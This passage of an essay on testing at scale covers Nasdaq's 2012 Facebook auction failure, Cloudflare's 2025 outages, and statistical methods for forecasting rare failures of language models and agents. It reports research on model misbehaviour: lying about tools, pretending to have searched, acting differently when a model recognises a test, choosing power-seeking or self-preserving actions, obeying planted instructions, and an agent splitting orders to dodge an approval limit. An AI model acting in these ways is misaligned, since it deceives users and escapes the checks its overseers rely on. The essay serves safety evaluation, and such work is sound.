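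The purchasing agent's owner can test the whole chain by having the agent attempt an order thousands of times too large, through the same harness and payment provider it will use live. The account should hold very little money in case no limit stops the order. But a low balance could also make the payment fail, so the owner has to check which control rejected it.

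## Safety checks that failed at volumes never tested

Merrill Lynch's limits were so high that its mistaken orders never reached them. Checks at the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2012 and the internet company Cloudflare in 2025 did detect what they were designed to detect, but the software's response then brought each service down. Nasdaq's check had been in place through more than a year of smaller share sales, and Cloudflare's normal data had never come near the check's limit.

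### How Nasdaq's auction worked

Facebook's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 18 May 2012, after banks had sold 421 million of them to investors at $38 each. Nasdaq opens trading in a new stock with an auction. The SEC's order against the exchange, which Courthouse News quotes at length, describes how it worked:

1. From 7 a.m. brokers could send in orders to buy or sell. During a final period, usually 15 minutes, they could also see the likely price. They could cancel an order until the last moment.
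2. A program then worked out the price at which the most shares would change hands. This usually took one or two milliseconds.
3. A validation check compared the orders in that calculation with those in the matching engine, the program that carries out the trades.
4. If the two lists agreed, Nasdaq completed the trades and opened normal trading. If a broker had cancelled an order during the calculation, the lists differed and the program calculated again.

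Without the check, investors could have ended up with shares from orders they had cancelled in time. Nasdaq had used the check for new stocks since December 2010 and a similar one in its daily opening and closing auctions since 2006.

### A rehearsal with 40,000 orders

In the week before Facebook's IPO, Nasdaq ran test auctions on its live system, with brokers placing dummy orders for a made-up security. Nasdaq accepted at most 40,000 test orders, according to the SEC order quoted in jrvarma.in's *The NASDAQ Facebook Fiasco and Open Sourcing Exchange Software*. On the day of the IPO, brokers entered more than 496,000 orders, about 12.4 times the test limit.

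Nasdaq's chief executive, Robert Greifeld, said the software had failed despite thousands of hours of testing on "a hundred scenarios", the NZ Herald reported. But the total number of orders was probably the wrong quantity to test. The check reacted only to cancellations that arrived during the calculation, so an auction with 496,000 orders could have finished normally if none arrived then. A much smaller auction could have stalled if enough brokers cancelled within the same few milliseconds. Brokers also have little reason to cancel dummy orders in a test.

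According to the jrvarma.in post, the rules should have forced Nasdaq to postpone the sale once orders exceeded the number it had tested. Such a rule would have given Nasdaq a strong reason to run a realistic test, but it would not have limited the rate of cancellations.

### Why the calculation never finished

Suppose brokers cancel orders independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per second, and each calculation takes *t* seconds. The chance that nobody cancels during a calculation, so that the check passes, is

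chance of a clean pass = e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

Here e is about 2.718, and *rt* is the average number of cancellations during one calculation. Greifeld put the length of the Facebook calculation at 5 milliseconds. The cancellation rates below are only illustrative, chosen in the same proportion as the 40,000 and 496,000 orders:

| | Smaller auction | Larger auction |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations per second (*r*) | 40 | 496 |
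| Average number during one 5 ms calculation (*rt*) | 0.2 | 2.48 |
| Chance of a clean pass | 82% | 8% |
| Average time between cancellations | 25 ms | 2 ms |

If each attempt had started from the latest orders, an 8% chance of success would have been manageable, because the program would have needed about 12 attempts on average, or 60 milliseconds in total.

But each recalculation takes in only the next uncounted cancellation and any new orders that arrived before it. At 40 cancellations a second, this causes no trouble, because the program needs 5 milliseconds to process a cancellation and the next one arrives about 25 milliseconds later. At 496 a second, each 5-millisecond calculation moves the program's list of orders forward by only 2 milliseconds. After a minute, the list is about 36 seconds out of date, and the program is still recalculating.

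In this example, the program can handle 200 cancellations a second. At higher rates, it falls further behind for as long as the cancellations continue. A test at 40 a second, or even 150, would finish with at most a brief delay.

Larger auctions may also take longer to calculate, in which case the ratio of order numbers understates the increase in *rt*. If the smaller auction took 1.5 milliseconds, which is in the usual range, and the larger one took 5, *rt* would rise about 41-fold, from 0.06 to 2.48, although the number of orders is only 12.4 times as high.

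The real auction began its final calculation at 11:05 a.m. When Nasdaq forced it to complete at 11:30, the program had taken in orders only up to 11:11. If the program fell behind steadily, it processed about six minutes of orders in 25 minutes, so cancellations were arriving roughly four times as fast as it could process them. However, according to Nasdaq's account in the Federal Register (2012), the exchange added orders to the auction in real time until 11:11, so the delay may have begun more suddenly.

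### What happened when Nasdaq removed the check

Nasdaq's managers and engineers held an emergency call. The engineers knew that the validation check was blocking the auction but not exactly why, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines NASDAQ for Violations Surrounding Facebook IPO*. Themis Trading's *Tales From The Hoodie* (2013) reports that the senior vice-president for the trading system hadn't known the check existed.

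The engineers proposed switching to a duplicate matching engine and deleting the code that ran the check. They knew the auction would then include some cancelled orders, so Nasdaq planned to take the other side of those trades itself, although its rules did not allow it to. They expected to miss only the cancellations from the last fraction of a second.

The auction finished at 11:30:09, with 75.7 million shares sold at $42. Its list of orders was 19 minutes old, because nobody had checked how far behind the program was. The SEC (2013) found that the auction left out more than 38,000 orders that should have taken part. About 8,000 of them entered the market when normal trading opened, and the other 30,000 were stuck for over two hours. Because the auction also ignored 19 minutes of cancellations, Nasdaq owed buyers more than 3 million shares, worth about $129 million.

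Removing the check also stopped Nasdaq from telling brokers which of their orders had gone through, because the program that sent confirmations ran only after the check had passed. Nobody on the call knew this. Until 1:50 p.m., many brokers could not tell how many Facebook shares they held. When Nasdaq then released about 13,000 of the stuck orders, the share price fell 93 cents.

Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC called it the largest ever against an exchange. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 4626* (2013) also approved up to $62 million in compensation for brokers. Themis Trading cites estimates that brokers lost more than $350 million.

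In a later ruling on investors' lawsuits, *In re Facebook, Inc., IPO Securities and Derivative Litigation* (2013), Judge Sweet drew on the SEC order and the investors' allegations, which he had to assume were true at that stage. He wrote that earlier testing had shown the program took in one cancellation at a time. But Nasdaq had not tested how to get out of the resulting loop or what would happen with the check switched off. If the earlier test did reveal the flaw, nobody on the emergency call used the result.

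Nasdaq later stopped accepting orders once it had made the final calculation, according to Computerwoche's *Nasdaq's Facebook glitch came from race conditions*. If the exchange also holds back cancellations during the calculation, *r* becomes zero and the first attempt always passes. Investors can no longer cancel in the last few milliseconds, but that is a small loss if it lets the auction finish. Nasdaq could have done something similar on the day by telling brokers that cancellations sent during the calculation had come too late, but Seward & Kissel report that the officials never discussed it.

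By Nasdaq's own analysis, the delay also did not change the price, since an auction at 11:05 would have produced the same $42. If a rule had frozen the order list after, say, 100 failed attempts, trading would have opened within about a second.

### Cloudflare's limit of 200 entries

Cloudflare's network stands between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to Bot Management, a security tool that uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request that it considers. Cloudflare produces a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network so that the model can keep up with attackers.

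The software set aside memory for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60. With more than three times the space it needed, the limit had no effect in normal use. The report gives this sequence, in UTC:

1. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the file. The query behind the file asked for a table's columns without naming a database. Its account had previously seen the columns in one database, and it now saw those in a second one too.
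2. The query returned duplicate rows, and the file grew past 200 features.
3. The software on each machine compared the number of features with the limit and correctly returned an error. The code that received the error had no instructions for handling it, so the program crashed.
4. From about 11:20 visitors to many websites saw an error page.

Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 rows gives only 120. The number of rows must have more than tripled to pass 200, unless the normal file held more rows than the 60 or so features in use. Its report doesn't explain the difference.

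At first the failure came and went. Only some of the database machines had the new permissions, so every five minutes the network could receive a good file or a bad one. The engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to fail at the same time. At 14:24 they stopped the production of new files, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic using an old file. Customers trying to log in again then overloaded the control panel until about 15:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

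#### Two versions of the software, two failures

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic-handling software, so the same bad file reached both the old and new versions. The new version crashed. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked real visitors. Customers on the old version who did not use the score noticed nothing.

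The old version's failure was milder for most customers but harder to spot. An error page is obvious, whereas a shop that blocks its own shoppers may notice only that it has fewer visitors than usual. A plausible but false total misled Citigroup's trader in a similar way.

#### A kill switch that caused the next outage

After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to add more kill switches, which let engineers turn off a faulty feature across the network. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, an existing kill switch caused another outage. It affected 28% of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

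Engineers had used this kill switch successfully several times, but never on a rule whose action was to run a further set of rules. When they did, the switch skipped the rule as intended, but a later step looked for the skipped rule's results, found none and failed. Cloudflare reported that this error had gone undetected for many years. A reliability engineer still strongly recommends kill switches in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), because systems eventually behave in ways nobody expected. That seems right, but the earlier successes were evidence only that the switch worked on the kinds of rule engineers had already switched off.

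#### What Cloudflare changed

Before these outages, Cloudflare released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, and automatically reversed a release that caused errors. Configuration changes, such as updates to the feature file, skipped those stages and reached the whole network within seconds.

By spring 2026 Cloudflare had extended staged release to configuration on the systems that handle customers' traffic. A machine that receives a file it can't read now keeps the last good one or, if it has none, lets traffic through without a bot score. Cloudflare also banned the instruction that had turned the error into a crash, except in tests and build scripts, and AI reviewers flag code that breaks the rule. In April more than 200 staff practised how to get into the company's systems during an outage, because its own security tools had slowed the repairs.

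Cloudflare expects the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system withdrew it. This is plausible, because either change might have been enough. Staged release would have limited how far the bad file spread, and keeping the old file would have made the bad one harmless wherever it arrived. But staged release takes time, and Cloudflare needs to update its bot detection quickly. Keeping the old file has a much smaller drawback, since a bot model that is a few minutes out of date is still useful.

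### Testing the response to a limit

At both companies, the test that mattered was whether the service could continue after the check had found a problem. Designers had several possible responses to choose from:

| Response | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | Nasdaq's auction | the calculation never finished |
| Stop the program | Cloudflare's new software in November | visitors saw error pages |
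| Continue with a default value | Cloudflare's old software in November | some websites blocked real visitors |
| Keep the last good version | Cloudflare since 2026 | bot detection is slightly out of date |
| Let everything through | Cloudflare since 2026, if no good file exists | websites go without bot scores for a while |

The right response to a failed check depends on the system. Letting traffic through makes sense for a bot score, since most websites would rather admit some bots than go offline. It would be a poor choice for the purchasing agent's $100 approval rule, because a fault in the rule would then let every order through unapproved. For a payment, it is safer to stop and report the fault.

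Testing how software responds to an oversized file can take little work. Cloudflare could have given a file with 201 features to one test machine for each version of its software. It could also have lowered the limit to 50 on a test machine, so that the ordinary file exceeded it. Either test would probably have revealed the crash and the false scores within minutes.

Nasdaq's failure depended on how fast cancellations arrived, so its testers needed to send them continuously and at an increasing rate until the auction stopped finishing. If they couldn't generate enough, they could have slowed the calculation down instead. In the simple model, the chance of a clean pass depends only on *rt*, the cancellation rate multiplied by the calculation time, so it is 8% both for 40 cancellations a second during a 62-millisecond calculation and for 496 a second during a 5-millisecond one. A slowed-down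 test would have exposed the loop, but not other faults that appear only with hundreds of thousands of orders.

They also needed to run the auction with the check switched off. One such test, with a few dozen orders, could have revealed that confirmations depended on the check. Any safeguard that staff may have to disable in an emergency needs the same test, because other parts of the system may rely on it.

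Agents are more exposed to Nasdaq's kind of failure because they take much longer to decide. Suppose a harness lets an agent update a customer table only if nobody else has changed the table since the agent read it. If the agent needs 20 seconds to decide and the staging copy changes once every 100 seconds, *rt* is 0.2, and 82% of updates succeed at the first attempt. If the live table changes 12.4 times as often, or about once every eight seconds, only 8% do. The agent then needs about 12 attempts per update on average, and each attempt adds to the token bill.

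A narrower check would help, such as one that compares only the customer record the agent is about to change. As with the accounting agent, the harness also needs a maximum number of attempts. If the last attempt fails, it can lock the record briefly or hand the update to a person. The owner can test this on the staging copy by having a script change the same record every second. If the agent takes 20 seconds to decide, almost every attempt will fail, and the owner can see whether the harness stops at the maximum and what it does with the unfinished update.

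## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of runs

A tester who knows what makes an update fail can cause the failure in minutes. Other failures have no known trigger and occur once in several thousand runs. A trial of 50 tasks will probably miss them, but a company that runs its agent a million times a day will see them daily. If the trial had 3,000 runs, the scale ratio for runs is about 333 after one day of deployment.

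### The rule of three

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean trial, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

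*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, because an agent that fails that often still has a 5% chance of completing the trial without failing. At a million runs a day, that would mean up to 1,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. By the same rule, Chen's 189 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 1.6%.

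The bound covers only how often failures happen, not how much they cost. If one failure costs $50,000, as the accounting agent's did, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means an average loss of $50 per run. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which similarly multiplies failure rates by the number of queries, the comparisons between models change when gibberish counts as a failure.

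#### Independence and the mix of tasks

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent and drawn from the same mix of tasks as live use. Suppose a trial consists of 30 tasks run 100 times each, and the agent always fails at certain kinds of task that make up 5% of live use. The chance that none of the 30 tasks is of these kinds is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%, however often the testers repeat them. The agent could complete all 3,000 runs without a failure and still fail 50,000 times a day in a deployment that handles a million tasks daily. The right *n* for detecting such failures is the 30 separate tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of live tasks that the agent always fails.

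Failures in deployment can also share a cause and happen at the same time. Cloudflare's network could have had a tiny average error rate for years before one bad file reached every machine.

Small differences in wording can change how often a model gives harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%.

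Testers can invalidate the rule by fixing the agent and restarting the count after every failure. Even if the fixes don't work, an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs will eventually complete 3,000 clean runs in a row, after about 20 attempts on average.

#### The chance of a new kind of failure

A developer who has dealt with every failure seen so far mainly wants to know how likely the next run is to produce a new kind of failure. Biologists have a similar problem with undiscovered species. The standard Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 3,000 runs produced six kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next run will produce a new kind is about 6/3,000, or 1 in 500.

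*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if testers check it after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a Good-Turing bound, even one valid for only a single look at the data. The basic method still assumes independent runs drawn from the mix of tasks seen in deployment, though the paper extends it to cases where the test tasks differ from that mix in ways the tester knows about. The method also needs a consistent way to decide whether two failures are of the same kind.

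### Forecasting from the highest risks in a test

A run with no failures provides little information if the tester records only that outcome. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

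Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this variation to forecast failures that a test hadn't yet produced. For each test query, they estimated the probability *p* of the bad output, which they call the elicitation probability. They then extended the pattern of the highest probabilities to a larger number of queries:

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). A higher score means a riskier query.
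2. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share *S* of queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores.
4. Set *S* to 1/*n* to find the score that one query in *n* should exceed:

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

5. Convert that score back to a probability, *p* = e<sup>−e<sup>−ψ</sup></sup>.

(The paper prints a minus sign before *b*, but the plus sign follows from its own previous line.)

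Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these probabilities are 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup>, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of queries rose tenfold. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase:

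| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The forecast is that one query in 100,000 will produce a bad output about once in 60 tries, even though the test may not have produced any.

Small chances of a bad output also add up across queries. If each of *n* queries gets one answer, and query *i* has probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>). For 10,000 queries with a one-in-10,000 chance each, that is 63%.

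#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested whether a model would give instructions for making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also tested whether it would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions in multiple-choice questions, under system messages that gave it different jobs. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and for up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one bad output.

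They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal curve to all the scores, so that ordinary queries largely determine the forecast for the extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
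| Dangerous instructions | share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous instructions | chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | highest probability for any query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices | share of queries above a set probability | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better throughout, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability for dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. In most of these misses, the forecast and the actual probability were both very small, so the errors matter less than their size would otherwise imply. The line underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72%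 for the normal curve. Underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score forecasts that can penalise them more heavily.

For most of the tests on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one exact sentence, or a keyword in it, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or more full answers to each of 10,000 queries. The average error was only 0.17, and in three-quarters of cases the forecast was right about whether any query's probability would exceed 50%. The larger query sets came from the same generator as the test queries, so the experiments show how well the method handles more queries of the same kind, but not different ones.

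#### Cheaper estimates

Sampling thousands of answers per query takes a lot of compute. To need fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-hundredth of an occurrence. The method matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers, but it requires access to the model's internals.

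They also forecast the highest risk among unseen queries. They randomly split one collection of 309 requests, each with 25 rewordings, into test and deployment sets. Most of the unseen queries therefore closely resembled queries in the test set, and the deployment set was only a little over twice as large, which made the forecast much easier than one from 1,000 queries to a million.

The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and concentrates sampling on answers that seem to be heading towards the bad output. It pauses partway through generating a batch, copies those answers, drops some of the others, and adjusts how much each remaining answer counts so that the estimate stays unbiased. With 14,336 samples, it estimated the probability of a toxic story at about 1 in 80,000, close to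 the result from a million ordinary samples. But individual estimates varied widely, and the best settings were only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while some were less efficient.

### When the forecast is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection. They measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a line fitted to results from 250 prompts gave a forecast for another 2,050 prompts that was about 60 times too low.

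They attribute errors like this to the shape of the risk curve and to rare kinds of input. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, but ten billion live prompts will contain about a hundred. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary prompts. A better formula can't solve this if the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts is a poor predictor of its behaviour on the rare ones.

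Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model to make its risk easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, used the test set to forecast risk in the deployment set, and penalised the model for the error. They allowed only changes that lowered a prompt's risk, so that the model could not become more predictable by becoming riskier. The squared error on new prompts fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps, so typical errors were about eight and four times smaller. On the toxic prompts, squared error fell by a median factor of only 3.3. The method requires training the model, so a company that rents one from a provider cannot use it.

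### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI reuses real prompts instead of inventing test prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to the new model's real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

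OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
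| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low.

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was not more accurate overall (p = 0.66). For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, it beat the simple forecast in 8 of 11 cases. Those are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release, although 11 cases are too few to be conclusive. The team also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before anyone had looked at the results, so they were not made entirely in advance.

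To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay, not from a change in what users asked. The replay caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect replay no error would have exceeded about 2.5-fold. One likely cause is that the replay ran on different software from the one that served real users. A company that replays last month's purchase requests through a new version of its agent should therefore use the live harness and replace only the payment step.

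#### How rare a failure can be

Replay finds only failures common enough to appear in the sample. If 700,000 conversations contain no failures of some kind, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 233,000 on the rate of that failure. Williams and colleagues claim a much weaker bound for kinds of failure that nobody has yet described. They assume that their automated audit will detect a new kind only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the sample can rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would overstate the results of such an audit, because it assumes that the tester recognises every failure.

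Replayed conversations can be harder for a model to recognise as tests than artificial ones. When asked whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluations as tests. If models behave better when they recognise a test, even a million artificial runs could underestimate the failure rate.

#### Replaying an agent's work

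An agent's conversations are harder to replay because a new model that repeats past work with real tools could delete files or send messages. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model was then asked to pick the real session from a pair. Its error rate was 11.6% without these resources and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

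That is encouraging, but a session can look realistic and still lead to a different failure rate. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, OpenAI found that the rates were close to the real ones, "just about, within error bars". The method also replays only the last stage of each session, so the earlier steps still come from the old model. A new model that would make a small mistake at step 5 and a serious one at step 50 may look safe when it starts from the old model's work at step 49.

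### Searching an agent's possible actions

Replay varies the situation but usually takes only one answer from each. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, instead take one task and search through the different things an agent might do. Their program, BOA, builds a tree of possible actions:

1. The model proposes up to ten continuations, each only four tokens long.
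2. A second model estimates how safe each branch is.
3. BOA explores many branches at first, then concentrates on those that look most dangerous.
4. When a branch contains a complete tool request, a test environment carries it out, and BOA starts a new tree from the result.
5. BOA drops branches that are much less likely than a typical sequence of the same length. The user chooses the cut-off.

The result is a safety score:

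safety score = total probability of the safe sequences / total probability of all sequences above the cut-off

Suppose the purchasing agent gets a $400 order. It asks for approval with probability 0.90, pays without asking with probability 0.06, and splits the order to stay under the limit with probability 0.04. Its score is 0.90. A test that checks only the agent's most likely action would record it as safe, even though it would mishandle about 100 of every 1,000 such orders.

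Lin and colleagues tried BOA on four open models with 72 tasks, though the selection procedure they describe would give only 48. Even on tasks that all four models had handled safely in a single run on the most likely path, the best average score was 0.88. They also used the search to compare safeguards against instructions planted by an attacker. Telling Qwen2.5-14B not to trust outside text raised its score from 0.42 to 0.93 on seven such attacks. General safety reminders lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.40 to 0.33.

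The experiments don't establish that searching is better than running the agent repeatedly. For most of the models, BOA used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs, but Lin and colleagues compared it with only one run. If a task has a score of 0.88, 20 ordinary runs have a 92% chance of including at least one unsafe result. The search should be more valuable for rarer failures, as long as they are above the cut-off. The scores may also understate how safely the agent behaves in live use. Lin and colleagues describe the score in their experiments as the fraction of explored sequences that are safe, and BOA deliberately explores the dangerous ones. If they didn't weight each sequence by its probability, unsafe sequences would count too heavily.

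### Causes that the trial doesn't contain

None of these methods can forecast a failure whose cause is missing from the trial. Suppose Summer Yue had run her email agent 3,000 times on the test inbox without a problem. The rule of three would have given a bound of 1 in 1,000 for inboxes of that size, but no bound for an inbox large enough to trigger compaction. Fitting a line to the riskiest of those runs or searching the agent's possible actions would have had the same limit, because in every run the agent still had a complete record that included its instructions.

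The same problem arises when the mix of users changes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) forecasts the success of many attacks from a few attempts per query, and warns that the whole forecast may change if the queries do. An attacker who sees one approach fail will try another, so live queries may become less like those in the test set for as long as the agent is in use.

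Replaying real usage is the test most likely to include an unexpected cause of failure, because some users may already have enormous inboxes or corrupted records. But past conversations can't show how people will use a tool that didn't exist at the time. If a company gives its purchasing agent access to a second bank account, for example, no replay of last month's orders will include a payment from that account. Williams and colleagues therefore don't claim that their forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

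## How large a test must be, and what a smaller one can show

Some failures appear only above a certain size, so anyone planning a trial must decide how large to make it. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems each year at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU.

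### Twice the past peak

Messages include orders, changes and cancellations, as well as the replies a firm receives. The test has to cover the firm's trading software and its safeguards, including the limits on each order, the live monitoring, and the "kill functionality" that cancels all open orders at once. A firm therefore has to show that it can still cancel its orders when messages arrive at twice the past peak. Knight Capital's monitoring tool fell behind in heavy trading and might well have failed such a test.

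The rule doesn't specify the period over which a firm should count its messages. Suppose a firm received 3 million messages in 8.5 hours on its busiest day, an average of 98 a second, but 5,000 of them arrived in a single second. The firm could spread 6 million test messages evenly over the same 8.5 hours, at 196 a second, and never reproduce that burst.

The law requires firms to limit an algorithm's first live trades but gives no figures. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must cap the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of markets it uses. The regulation's introduction calls for "cautious limits" and closer monitoring, but each firm decides what counts as cautious.

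Stock exchanges and other trading venues have their own rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). It looks back much further:

| | Trading firms | Trading venues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | messages, and volume of trading | messages per second |
| Period for the past peak | six months | five years |
| Load the system must handle | twice the peak | twice the peak |
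| Where stress tests start | twice the peak | the peak, with higher loads to follow |
| How often | once a year | before a new system goes live, then at least once a year |

A short look-back period can make the test too easy. If a firm handled 10,000 messages a second in March but no more than 3,000 since June, its December test needs to reach only 6,000, well below the March load. An exchange with the same history would still have to allow for 20,000.

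### Whether doubling would have caught a 12-fold jump

Nasdaq's Facebook auction in 2012 drew 12.4 times as many orders as the exchange had accepted in its test. Neither European rule applied to Nasdaq then, but the case shows that a test at twice the past peak can be much smaller than the real event. If the 40,000 orders accepted in the test had been the past peak, a doubled test would have used 80,000, and the real auction would still have been 6.2 times as large.

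The rate of cancellations, not the number of orders, stopped the auction. In the simple model described earlier, the program could handle 200 cancellations a second but received 496. With a past peak of 40 a second, a test at double the peak would have run at 80 and finished normally. Doubling would have exposed the fault only if the past peak had been above 100.

A count of messages across the whole exchange would have been even less informative. The 496,000 orders arrived over about four hours, or about 34 a second on average, which is a light load for a large stock exchange. Nasdaq could have passed a test at twice its system-wide peak without coming close to the conditions that stalled the auction.

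Two other parts of the venue rule fit the case better. Stress tests must cover every phase of trading, including auctions, and must identify the conditions under which the system fails, starting from the five-year peak. Finding the point of failure is more useful than testing at a fixed multiple, because the owner can compare the load at which the system breaks with any forecast.

Testing at twice the past peak suits a system with a long history and moderate growth, but an agent in its first months has neither. If its traffic grows by 20% a month, it passes twice the old peak in less than four months and reaches almost nine times the old peak by the next annual test. If a purchasing agent has only ever placed $20 orders, a test at twice the past peak uses $40 orders, which are too small to trigger the $100 approval rule.

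Doubling the test volume also does little to prepare for mistakes, which don't have to resemble past activity. Citigroup's trader entered a basket more than 7,600 times the intended size. A test at twice the firm's normal volume could have consisted entirely of ordinary orders, none large enough to reach a hard limit.

### Guidance on testing the limits themselves

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) addresses this gap in its non-binding guidance for national regulators, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Regulators had reviewed firms' order limits because of the 2022 flash crash that Citigroup's basket caused, and the briefing followed that review.

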